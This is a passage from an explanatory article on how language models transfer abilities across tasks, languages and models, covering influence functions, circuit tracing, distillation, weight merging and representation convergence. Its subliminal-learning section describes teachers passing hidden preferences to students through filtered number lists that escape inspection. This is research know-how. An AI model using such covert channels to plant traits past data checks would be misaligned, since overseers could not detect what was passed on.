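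The comparison between languages is more systematic, though it used only two prompts. For each model, the researchers took the ten English passages that most influenced its answer to an English prompt. They then translated the prompt and answer into Korean and Turkish and recalculated the passages' influence. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated answers in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

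This is some of the most direct support for Hu's idea that larger models borrow more from other tasks. It suggests that a large model can learn something from an English text that helps it answer in Korean, while a small one learns mainly from text with the same words. But the scores don't measure how much worse the Korean answers would be without English training, and none of the experiments tracked an ability as it emerged.

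Influence was also spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the prompt. In the eight cases the researchers plotted for the largest model, no passage had an influence score above 1. Removing one document would change little, so an ablation has to remove a whole kind of text.

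One limit on abstraction remained even in the largest model. A passage had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero, which fits the reversal curse.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same method to compare how models recall facts with how they solve mathematical problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and simple equations. The researchers then ranked 5 million training documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each answer.

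If a model solves slope problems with a general procedure, a document that helps with one pair of points should help with others too. The researchers therefore checked whether documents had similar influence scores for different questions. In three of the four combinations of model and mathematical task, a document's influence on one problem strongly predicted its influence on another of the same type. Most factual questions showed no such relation. Control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning didn't show it either, so similar wording is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the format of the written steps accounted for some of the correlation.

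The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers themselves:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Gaps in the sample of 5 million documents don't fully explain why answers to arithmetic problems were missing from the top documents. The researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample for 13 of the 20 problems, but those documents had little influence. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps, so answers may be missing from the top documents simply because the sample didn't contain them.

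Documents explaining how to calculate a slope did appear near the top. For the larger model, all 20 slope questions had at least one such document among the top 100, with the method given either as a formula or in program code. For the smaller model, 16 of the 20 did. The models apparently learned a method from these documents and applied it to new numbers.

Not all of this is transfer, since text that explains how to calculate slopes directly trains a model for a test of slope calculation, even if the numbers are new. Code that calculates a slope is a better candidate for a separate source task when the question is in ordinary language. Ruis and colleagues found no general correlation in influence between different types of mathematical problem. They therefore have good evidence that models reuse a procedure within one type of problem, but much weaker evidence that skill at one type helps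 with another.

Code was common among the influential documents for all the mathematical tasks. Material from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared near the top of the rankings about ten times as often as expected from its share of the training data. But code was also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so the rankings can't show whether code helped overall. The ablation studies tested that directly.

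### How reliable the scores are

To check the method, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed the documents with the highest influence scores, and trained it again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random, and also more than when they chose documents with a simpler measure of similarity. This shows that the scores can identify useful documents in fine-tuning data, though the main training text is much larger and more varied.

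Ruis and colleagues' main results could still be misleading if the most important documents were too rare to appear in the sample, because the models might then be retrieving answers from texts that nobody examined. The researchers consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the relevance of the top documents supports their view, but they describe their results as evidence rather than proof.

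In a broader test, however, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most settings (*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*). They attribute this to errors in approximating H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a stable point, and a more basic problem with the definition of influence. The definition relies on parameter changes producing corresponding changes in behaviour, which often does not happen in large models.

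These results don't directly contradict each other, because a method can fail in most settings and still work in one. But an investigator should test the scores on the model being studied. A good way to do this is to follow the retraining check, training one version without the top-ranked documents and another without an equal number of random documents, then comparing the ability itself. If the two versions do equally well, the ranking has not found the source.

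### Features and circuits

Researchers can also start tracing an ability inside the network. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they look for features, which are patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, such as a city or the idea of smallness. A circuit is a group of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. If two tasks use the same circuit, the model has not learned them separately.

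Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. They then mapped how these features led to the answer for a given prompt. The map describes the second network, so they tested it on the original model by suppressing or activating features and observing the result.

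In one test, researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas were active before the model gave the correct answer, Austin. This alone is only a correlation, since those features might respond to any mention of Dallas without affecting the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This shows that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state, although it also had a shortcut that bypassed that step.

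#### The same features in different languages

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used similar but not identical circuits each time, with separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word and the language. Of the 27 features in the groups that seemed independent of language, 20 were active in all three cases, but only ten were important enough to appear in the simplified maps for all three.

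The interventions support the idea that the shared part affects the model's answers. When the researchers replaced the features for finding an opposite with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language it was prompted in. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. These results call for some caution because the synonym features had to be about four times as active as usual before the answer changed, which is outside the model's normal range.

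To see how general this was, the researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs about many topics and on translations of those paragraphs. They measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If 200 features are active in English and 200 in French, with 100 in common, the overlap is 100 ÷ 300, or 33%. They compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs, because some features are active on almost any text.

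Claude 3.5 Haiku's active features overlapped more between languages than a smaller model's did, especially when the languages had different scripts. Anthropic's summary reports that the shared proportion is more than twice the smaller model's. This agrees with the growth in cross-language influence that Grosse and colleagues found by a different method. But the comparison covers only two models, which may differ in more than size, and it counts active features without testing what they do. Showing that larger models *use* more shared features would require interventions on models of several sizes.

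A shared feature also doesn't show which text the model learned it from. The model might have learned to find opposites in French from French text alone, with English text later strengthening the same features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) comes closer to addressing this problem by retraining models on different mixtures of languages. Shared circuits formed even when no language was dominant, so they don't depend on English being the main source. Measuring the transfer itself would still require a comparison like the one in *ATLAS*.

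#### One addition feature in several tasks

The clearest example of reuse between tasks involves addition. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the circuit estimates the size of the answer while another finds its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which makes the model more likely to give an answer ending in 5.

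The same feature was active in texts that contain no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it helped predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In an academic reference, it was active just before the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

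The model used part of its arithmetic circuit to complete a reference, which few people would consider an arithmetic task. Transfer should produce this kind of reuse inside a network. But the model may have learned the feature from sums, references and tables all at once, in which case no single one was the source. An ablation could separate these possibilities by removing ordinary sums from the training text and testing whether the model still predicts publication years.

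These cases don't show that most abilities work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Their method also takes attention patterns as given, although part of the circuit for finding opposites seemed to work by changing them.

### Facts that depend on the form of the question

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, provide the best evidence against broad sharing. They asked whether a model that has learned a fact can use it to answer any kind of question about that fact. If models use one stored copy of a fact for all such questions, a model that can name the capital of France should also pick it correctly from a list, provided it can answer multiple-choice questions in general.

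The researchers followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The facts covered capitals, official languages, the locations of landmarks and company headquarters, and the instruments that musicians play. They tested each fact in six formats, for a total of 1,380 fact-format pairs, and used ten wordings per format. They repeated the experiment on a related model with 32 billion parameters.

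A fact counted as learned in a format when the model's average score over the ten wordings exceeded 0.6. The score is the probability the model assigns to the first token of the correct answer, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and certainty gives 1. The threshold therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.60 for an open question, 0.70 for a multiple-choice question with four options, where guessing gives 0.25, and 0.80 for a true-or-false question, where guessing gives 0.5. The model counted as competent in a format once it had learned at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

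Together, these definitions determine the checkpoint by which the model should be able to use a fact in both formats. Suppose the model first names a capital correctly at checkpoint 20 and becomes competent at multiple choice at checkpoint 30. If the two formats share the fact, the model should be able to pick the capital from a list by checkpoint 30. Elhelo and colleagues call this co-emergence.

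They excluded 349 pairs that could not test the prediction fairly. In 174 of them, the model had learned the fact in that format first, so there was no earlier format it could have transferred from. In 113, the model was no longer competent in the format at the deadline, and in 62 it could no longer retrieve the fact in any other format. The last two exclusions applied only to pairs that had missed the deadline, so they bias the result towards the idea of shared facts. Counting those 175 pairs as failures would raise the failure rate from 47.9% to about 55%.

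Of the 1,031 pairs that remained, 47.9% missed the deadline. In the larger model, 50.3% did. The results varied considerably by format in the smaller model:

| Format in which the fact should appear | Facts tested | Appeared by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 148 | 72.3% |
| True or false | 219 | 65.3% |
| Open question | 163 | 49.7% |
| Fill in the blank | 175 | 47.4% |
| Choose the wrong answer | 191 | 41.9% |
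| Complete the sentence | 135 | 31.9% |

In the smaller model, the failure rate was similar at thresholds of 0.4 (50.9%) and 0.8 (49.2%), so the choice of 0.6 does not explain the failures. In the larger model, the rate fell from 44.7% to 33.5% between those two thresholds, but this drop is hard to interpret because the strictest threshold left only about two thirds as many pairs to test. The experiment gives no clear sign that the larger model shared facts better.

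#### Separate copies or harder questions

Some of the failures could occur even with a single copy of each fact. A person may recognise the capital of Mongolia in a list before they can name it, because recognition requires less knowledge. Consistent with this, facts that the smaller model had learned by completing sentences appeared in the other formats on time in 62% to 94% of cases. Facts it had learned through either kind of multiple choice did so in only 3% to 42% of cases, excluding true-or-false questions, which the model mastered very late.

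The low figure for completing sentences is also partly due to how the researchers selected the pairs. They excluded facts that the model had learned first by completing sentences, so that row contains only facts that were slower to appear in that format. But differences in difficulty can't explain everything, because even when the model had first learned a fact in a format that required it to produce the answer, the rate in other formats was sometimes as low as 40%.

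A statistical test suggests that different formats only partly share stored facts. In the final version of the smaller model, some facts were easier than others in every format, and this explained 35% of the variation in the log-probability of correct answers. Particular combinations of fact and format explained another 23%, which would not be expected if every format used a single copy of each fact equally. Most of the rest came from differences in wording.

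Elhelo and colleagues also looked for separate copies inside four other models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of network components that the model needed for that combination and no other. In one set of results, on countries' official languages, disabling these components reduced accuracy on the chosen combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%.

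This evidence comes from intervention, so it is stronger than the timing alone. It shows that part of the model's access to a fact is specific to the format. The formats may also share components, which the search would tend to leave out because it penalised any component whose removal affected other formats.

The separation also weakened when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In one test on the locations of landmarks, disabling the components for the tested format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Disabling the components for a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first. Reasoning apparently lets a model retrieve a fact in ways it would not when answering directly. A test that allows no reasoning may therefore underestimate how much a model can carry over from one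 task to another.

### Shared procedures and separate facts

Ruis and colleagues found that the same documents influenced answers to many problems of one type, while most factual questions depended on their own documents. Lindsey and colleagues found features that carry out general operations, such as finding an opposite or adding two digits, in several languages and tasks. Elhelo and colleagues, by contrast, followed single facts. A model may therefore share procedures and general features widely while its access to a particular fact depends on how someone asks for it.

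A plausible reason for this difference is that a procedure such as addition is useful in many training documents, so training favors one version that works everywhere. A fact about one company's headquarters appears in few documents, often in similar wording, so making it available in every format would improve the model's predictions little. Languages may show the same pattern. Elhelo and colleagues cite *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which found that how often a fact appeared was a better predictor of whether a model could recall it in a given language than transfer from other languages was.

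Training experiments also support the claim about procedures. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that briefly training models on abstract, rule-based sequences improves what they later learn from language, code and mathematics. These sequences contain no facts about the world, so any knowledge models gain from them must be procedural. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) finds that different kinds of sequence improve different skills, which suggests that the model learns particular procedures rather than a general aptitude.

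This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the researchers used different models and asked different questions. Lindsey and colleagues changed the language of a question but kept its form, while Elhelo and colleagues changed the form and kept the language. Ruis and colleagues varied neither. A direct test would apply the co-emergence method to procedures, for example by checking whether a model that has learned to calculate slopes in open questions can also do so in multiple-choice questions and program code. If procedures also missed their deadlines about half the time, the distinction between procedures and facts would be wrong.

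For now, transfer is a more plausible explanation for an ability that consists mainly of a procedure, such as arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, than for one that depends on recalling many separate facts, such as passing a broad exam. If an ability depends on recall, an investigator should test the same facts in several formats before concluding that a larger model learned new ones, since the smaller model may already have been able to recall them in a format the exam did not use.

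## Testing for knowledge taken from other models

Hu predicted that larger models would use knowledge from other models as well as from other tasks. Influence scores alone can't test the claim about other models. They may identify a useful training document, but they don't show whether another model wrote it.

An ability can pass from one model to another by four routes:

| Route | What passes | What record exists | What an outsider can check |
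|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | The teacher's answers, its written reasoning or its probabilities for each token | The developer's report and sometimes the published data | Compare the student with the same base model trained without the teacher |
| Synthetic training data | Exercises, documents or explanations that a model wrote to order | The developer's prompts and data files, which are often private | Search any published data for the target task and find out which model wrote it |
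| Model-written text on the web | Whatever people have posted, such as conversations with chatbots | Usually none, since many posts carry no label | Test a model whose training ended before the suspected teacher appeared |
| Merging of weights | The parameters themselves | The names of the parent models, if the developer lists them | Compare the parameters with those of suspected parents, if all are public |

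These routes overlap in practice. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) took much of the distillation data for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* from the web, including about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared on a public site and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They didn't have to query ChatGPT for any of these, and a developer collecting web pages for general training could pick up the same conversations without noticing.

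A model's release date can rule out a suspected teacher that came out later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model R1, describes an example. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out long working before it answers. The first such model was OpenAI's o1, launched in September 2024. DeepSeek's researchers wanted a model that had not learned from such working, so they took Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, and trained it by reinforcement learning. It then solved 22.3% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, compared with 7.9% for an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math-7B. The gain can't have come from o1's working. But the release date doesn't rule out earlier teachers such as ChatGPT, whose answers people had been posting since at least 2023.

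### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the student has to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible next tokens, instead of only predicting the token that actually came next. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, use this loss, written here in its simplest form:

loss = −Σ p_T(a) × log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p_T(a) is the teacher's probability for that token, and p_S(a) is the student's.

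Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1. The student gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In ordinary training, the student's loss would be −log 0.6, or about 0.51, and the student could reduce it to zero by giving Canberra a probability of 1. Its distillation loss is about 0.83, which it can reduce to a minimum of about 0.80 by copying the teacher's three probabilities exactly. The student therefore also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, which the correct answer alone would not show.

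Developers can also train on a weighted mixture of the two losses. Busbridge and colleagues used only the distillation loss in their main experiments, to separate the teacher's effect from that of the original text.

Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's probabilities. They can still use it as a teacher by fine-tuning a student model on text generated by the teacher, with the ordinary loss and each of the teacher's tokens treated as correct. Researchers call this hard-label distillation. They call it soft-label distillation when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

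In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies only its probabilities at each position. This variant is the hardest to detect from the data, because a search of the training text would find nothing written by the teacher. The developer's account of the training would be the only direct record.

### From copied style to working skills

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of exam knowledge, factual recall and programming, the models trained on broad conversations did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse, even with more imitation data. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the crowd workers had missed many of the factual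 errors.

Narrow imitation was much more successful. The researchers started from ten questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more like them. Models fine-tuned on these improved a great deal on the benchmark the original ten came from and approached ChatGPT's accuracy. In the terms used earlier, this was training on the test task, using examples written by another model.

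Similar style is reasonable evidence that a model was trained on another model's output, but weak evidence that it acquired the other model's abilities. To establish whether it acquired a particular ability, an investigator has to test that ability before and after the imitation training.

Two years later, DeepSeek passed on a much more demanding skill by fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table compares the fine-tuned Qwen models with GPT-4o and with a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher model. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of competition programming problems.

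| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1's student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| R1's student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| R1's student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse on the science and programming questions. Training on R1's samples had made it good at competition mathematics but not a stronger model overall.

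The most useful comparison is between the two models with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek's researchers gave one of them more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, but it scored about 26 points lower on AIME than the other, R1's student. They conclude that distillation is the better way to improve a small model, since reinforcement learning needs enormous computing power and may still do worse.

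This comparison shows that training on R1's output helped the model more than its own practice did, at least in the amounts used. It doesn't show how much of the benefit depended on R1's ability. To find out, someone would have to fine-tune the same base model on 800,000 samples from a weaker teacher, keeping the problems and answer lengths as similar as possible. If that student did nearly as well, the format of written reasoning would explain most of the gain, perhaps by drawing out knowledge the base model already had.

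The 2023 and 2025 results conflict less than they seem to. In both cases, students improved most on the kinds of task their training data covered. Gudibande and colleagues had expected broad imitation to require far more data or better base models, and DeepSeek had plenty of data and newer base models. R1's samples also included the working behind each answer. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which change mattered most.

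### What a student's score hides

The AIME scores of models distilled from R1 rise steadily with size, from 28.9% to 72.6%. Because these models all learned from R1, the trend shows how well models of different sizes absorb its skill, not how well they would have done without it.

The difference matters a great deal for judging whether an ability is emergent. In DeepSeek's early experiments with reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion made no meaningful progress on AIME, while models with 32 billion or more improved substantially. Someone who studied only these models would put the threshold somewhere between 16 and 32 billion parameters. Someone who studied R1's students would find the ability at 1.5 billion. (Even without a teacher the threshold isn't fixed, since Qwen2-Math-7B did improve with reinforcement learning, probably because its makers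 had specialised it in mathematics.)

Busbridge and colleagues measured the teacher's influence in a controlled way. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted this formula to the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + G × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's loss, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a student with unlimited size and data would end up with the teacher's loss. The factor G measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

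G = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T ÷ (d × L₀))^(1/f))^(−g × f)

L₀ is the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The remaining letters are constants the researchers fitted to the results. The predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, including for models stronger than those used in the fit.

An investigator would want to know L₀, because it reflects only the student's own size and data. The formula shows why nobody can work out L₀ from the student's loss alone: two students of the same size, trained on the same amount of text, can have different losses because they had different teachers. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, so a small teacher with plenty of training can have the same effect as a larger one with less.

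The correction can also go in either direction, because distillation can make a student score better or worse than its size would suggest. Distillation from a good teacher gives a lower loss than ordinary training when the amount of text is modest, but ordinary training does better with enough text. A better teacher can also produce a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but G grows, and beyond some point G grows by more than L_T falls.

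A student model that outperforms its teacher may also have inherited knowledge from it. In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, students outperformed the smaller teachers they had learned from.

The formula applies to models that learned by distillation throughout their main training, and it predicts loss rather than performance on tasks. Researchers therefore can't use it to correct the scores of R1's students, which DeepSeek fine-tuned after their main training. The only sound way to test those models is to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, with a weaker teacher and with no teacher. Outsiders can do this when the base models are public, as Qwen and Llama are.

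### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Searching the training data for the target task can only find influence that shows in the text. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely repeated:

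1. Instruct the teacher to love cats and think about them all the time.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, although the filter has removed every word from the lists. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for a few animals in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They found no effect between models that had started from different random values, so they thought the teacher and student had to share a base model.

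#### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues supported this condition with a proof, and Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a related result. The idea is easiest to follow for a single small step of training. Teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher's training changes them by Δ. This slightly alters all of the teacher's outputs, including those unrelated to what it learned. If J is the rate at which an unrelated output changes with each parameter, that output changes by about JΔ. A step of training to copy it moves the student's parameters by η × Jᵀ × JΔ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

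Δᵀ × (η × Jᵀ × JΔ) = η × |JΔ|²

The right-hand side contains a square, so it can't be negative. To a first approximation, copying any of the teacher's outputs either moves the student partly in the direction of the teacher's training or doesn't move it along that direction at all.

Suppose the teacher's training changes two parameters by +2 and −1. An unrelated output rises by 1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 3 for each unit of the second, so it changes by 2 − 3 = −1. With η = 0.1, copying this output changes the student's parameters by −0.1 and −0.3. The student's first parameter moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the overlap between the two models' changes is 2 × (−0.1) + (−1) × (−0.3) = 0.1, which is positive. Since the teacher's change improved its performance on its own task, the student improves slightly on that task too.

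If the student starts from different parameters, its J differs from the teacher's, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be negative. The argument also becomes less exact over many training steps, because both models drift away from the starting point.

Li and colleagues studied this kind of transfer with a small teacher network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher has ten outputs for the digits and several extra outputs that have no task. The student starts from the same parameters and learns only to copy the extra outputs, using images of random noise. It never sees a digit or a label, yet it classifies digits much better than chance. The student picks up more of the skill when there are more extra outputs, and random noise works better than real images because it activates more of the network. In these experiments, the transfer required the student and teacher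 to start from the same parameters.

#### A dispute about the training method

Nief and colleagues think that the effect depends on LoRA, a common shortcut for fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, whose size depends on its rank. After the Qwen model was trained on lists from a teacher that loved wolves, it mentioned wolves in 21% of its answers at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead. It also usually disappeared when the student had different general instructions during fine-tuning and testing.

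Later evidence shows that the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too broad. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) reported the effect in a Pythia model after training all 160 million of its parameters. Nief and colleagues may still be right about the Qwen model, since the two groups used different models and settings.

#### Transfer between different models

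Tang and colleagues also tested which properties the teacher and student need to share. They used Pythia and OLMo models that differed in their starting values, training text, the order of that text, size or design. Each student trained on lists of numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal. Control students trained on lists from the same model without that preference. The researchers then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did:

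| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting values, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting values and order of text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting values and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
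| Pythia, 160 and 410 million parameters | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every row, so none of the shared properties is necessary. Between Pythia and OLMo, 774 students beat every control, whereas fewer than about 230 did in 95% of cases when the results were randomly reshuffled. A common origin still made a large difference. The last column exaggerates the typical gain because it leaves out the students that did not beat every control. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after the students had trained on numbers for so long that they had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

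The developers of one set of Pythia models released them as having different starting values, but Tang and colleagues discovered that the values were the same. They had to retrain two models before they could test models with different starting values. An investigator who relies on a published description to rule out a shared origin could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

Soft-label distillation depended less on the teacher and student having a common origin. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, the researchers screened them for animal words, and the teacher supplied its probabilities. The teacher's preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. Among the smaller Pythia models, pairs that shared a base model had no consistent advantage.

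The results across model sizes don't fit Hu's expectation that larger models borrow more. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but picked up little from any of them. Transfer also depended on how the teacher had learned the preference. Teachers with similarly strong preferences for an animal could pass them on to very different degrees.

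The researchers then repeated the number experiment with checkpoints from different points in training. Early in training, the teachers could already learn the preference almost perfectly, but they passed little of it to the students. Transfer rose sharply later, at a point that varied between models. Tang and colleagues also paired early teachers with late students, and late teachers with early students, and found that the ability to pass on a preference develops separately from the ability to pick one up. A formula that multiplied one factor for the teacher by another for the student, and adjusted for how close the checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer in the Pythia models.

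This may partly explain the sharp rise, since the two factors multiply, as the success rates of separate skills do. It also means that a failed test with one pair of models does not show that the teacher has nothing to transfer, because the student may have been unable to learn from it.

#### What the numbers contain

To test how the lists carried the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers with others drawn at random. The new lists kept only how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, and ignored their order and the prompt. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across all the answers greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Different models therefore seem to carry the signal in different ways, so a filter for one kind of pattern may miss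 another.

Almost all of these experiments on language models concern preferences and dispositions, not skills. Tang and colleagues studied favourite animals, with smaller tests on trees and colours. None of their students learned to add or write programs from lists of numbers. The digit-recognition network did learn a skill, but the network was tiny and shared its starting values with the teacher. Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain a large model's unexpected success at mathematics. It is more relevant to the search for records, because a teacher can influence a student even when the student's data contain no trace that a person would recognise.

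### Merging weights

People can also transfer what one model has learned to another model of the same design by combining their parameters, without further training. The simplest way is to average the parameters. Another is to take the change that fine-tuning made to one copy of a base model and add it to another copy.

The LoRA experiments provide a measured case of this second method. An adapter is a separate set of values that someone can add to the base model's parameters:

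W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

W₀ is a table of parameters in the base model, B and A are the two smaller tables that LoRA trains, r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the change. Nief and colleagues report that the base Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With a rank-32 adapter and the default instructions that call it Qwen, it mentioned them in 50.4%. Removing those instructions while keeping the same adapter lowered the figure to 12.9%.

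The researchers also added the adapter only at certain words. For cats and eagles, adding it only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the instructions recovered most of the effect, while adding it everywhere else did little. A single test of a merged model can therefore miss something the merge transferred, so an investigator should repeat the test with the instructions used in fine-tuning.

This is a limited case, because one of the two parents was the unchanged base model and the transferred trait was a preference. For a skill, the investigator would test both parents and the merged model on the same questions. If one parent already had the skill, the merge is enough to explain it. If neither did, the merged model may have combined two of their skills, such as mathematics from one parent and a language from the other. The product test for separate skills would then apply.

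Merging leaves better evidence than the other routes, but only when the parameters are public. An outsider can then subtract the base model's parameters from those of the suspected merge and check whether the difference matches the change in a known fine-tuned model.

### Similar models that learned separately

Two models can also resemble each other because they learned about the same world. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different data or for different purposes. They treat images and text as two views of the same world, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on captions should both represent cats and dogs as similar to each other and different from bridges. Huh and colleagues expect larger models and more varied training to strengthen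 this convergence.

If they are right, a larger model may grow more similar to another model without having taken anything from it, so the growing similarity would not be evidence for Hu's claim.

Researchers disagree about whether this convergence occurs, partly because similarity is hard to measure. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' representations of a whole set of inputs at once and gives 1 if they match. Another, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the few inputs that each network places closest to a given input and counts how many the two networks share.

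Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can score higher even if they have nothing in common. There are two reasons:

- **Width.** Wider networks describe each input with more values. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA that unrelated networks reach by chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of values. The chance score for nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,000 inputs it is 10 ÷ 999, or about 1%.
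- **Depth.** Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers offer 2,304. The best of 2,304 chance results will usually be higher than the best of 144.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs, so that one network's representation of a cat might be paired with the other's representation of a bridge. They repeated this many times to measure the scores produced by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. When a score came from the best match between layers, they repeated the search for the best match on the shuffled inputs. After this correction, most of the growth in CKA with scale disappeared. Networks still had similar nearest neighbours, even when one processed images and the other text, but the distances between those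 neighbours did not match.

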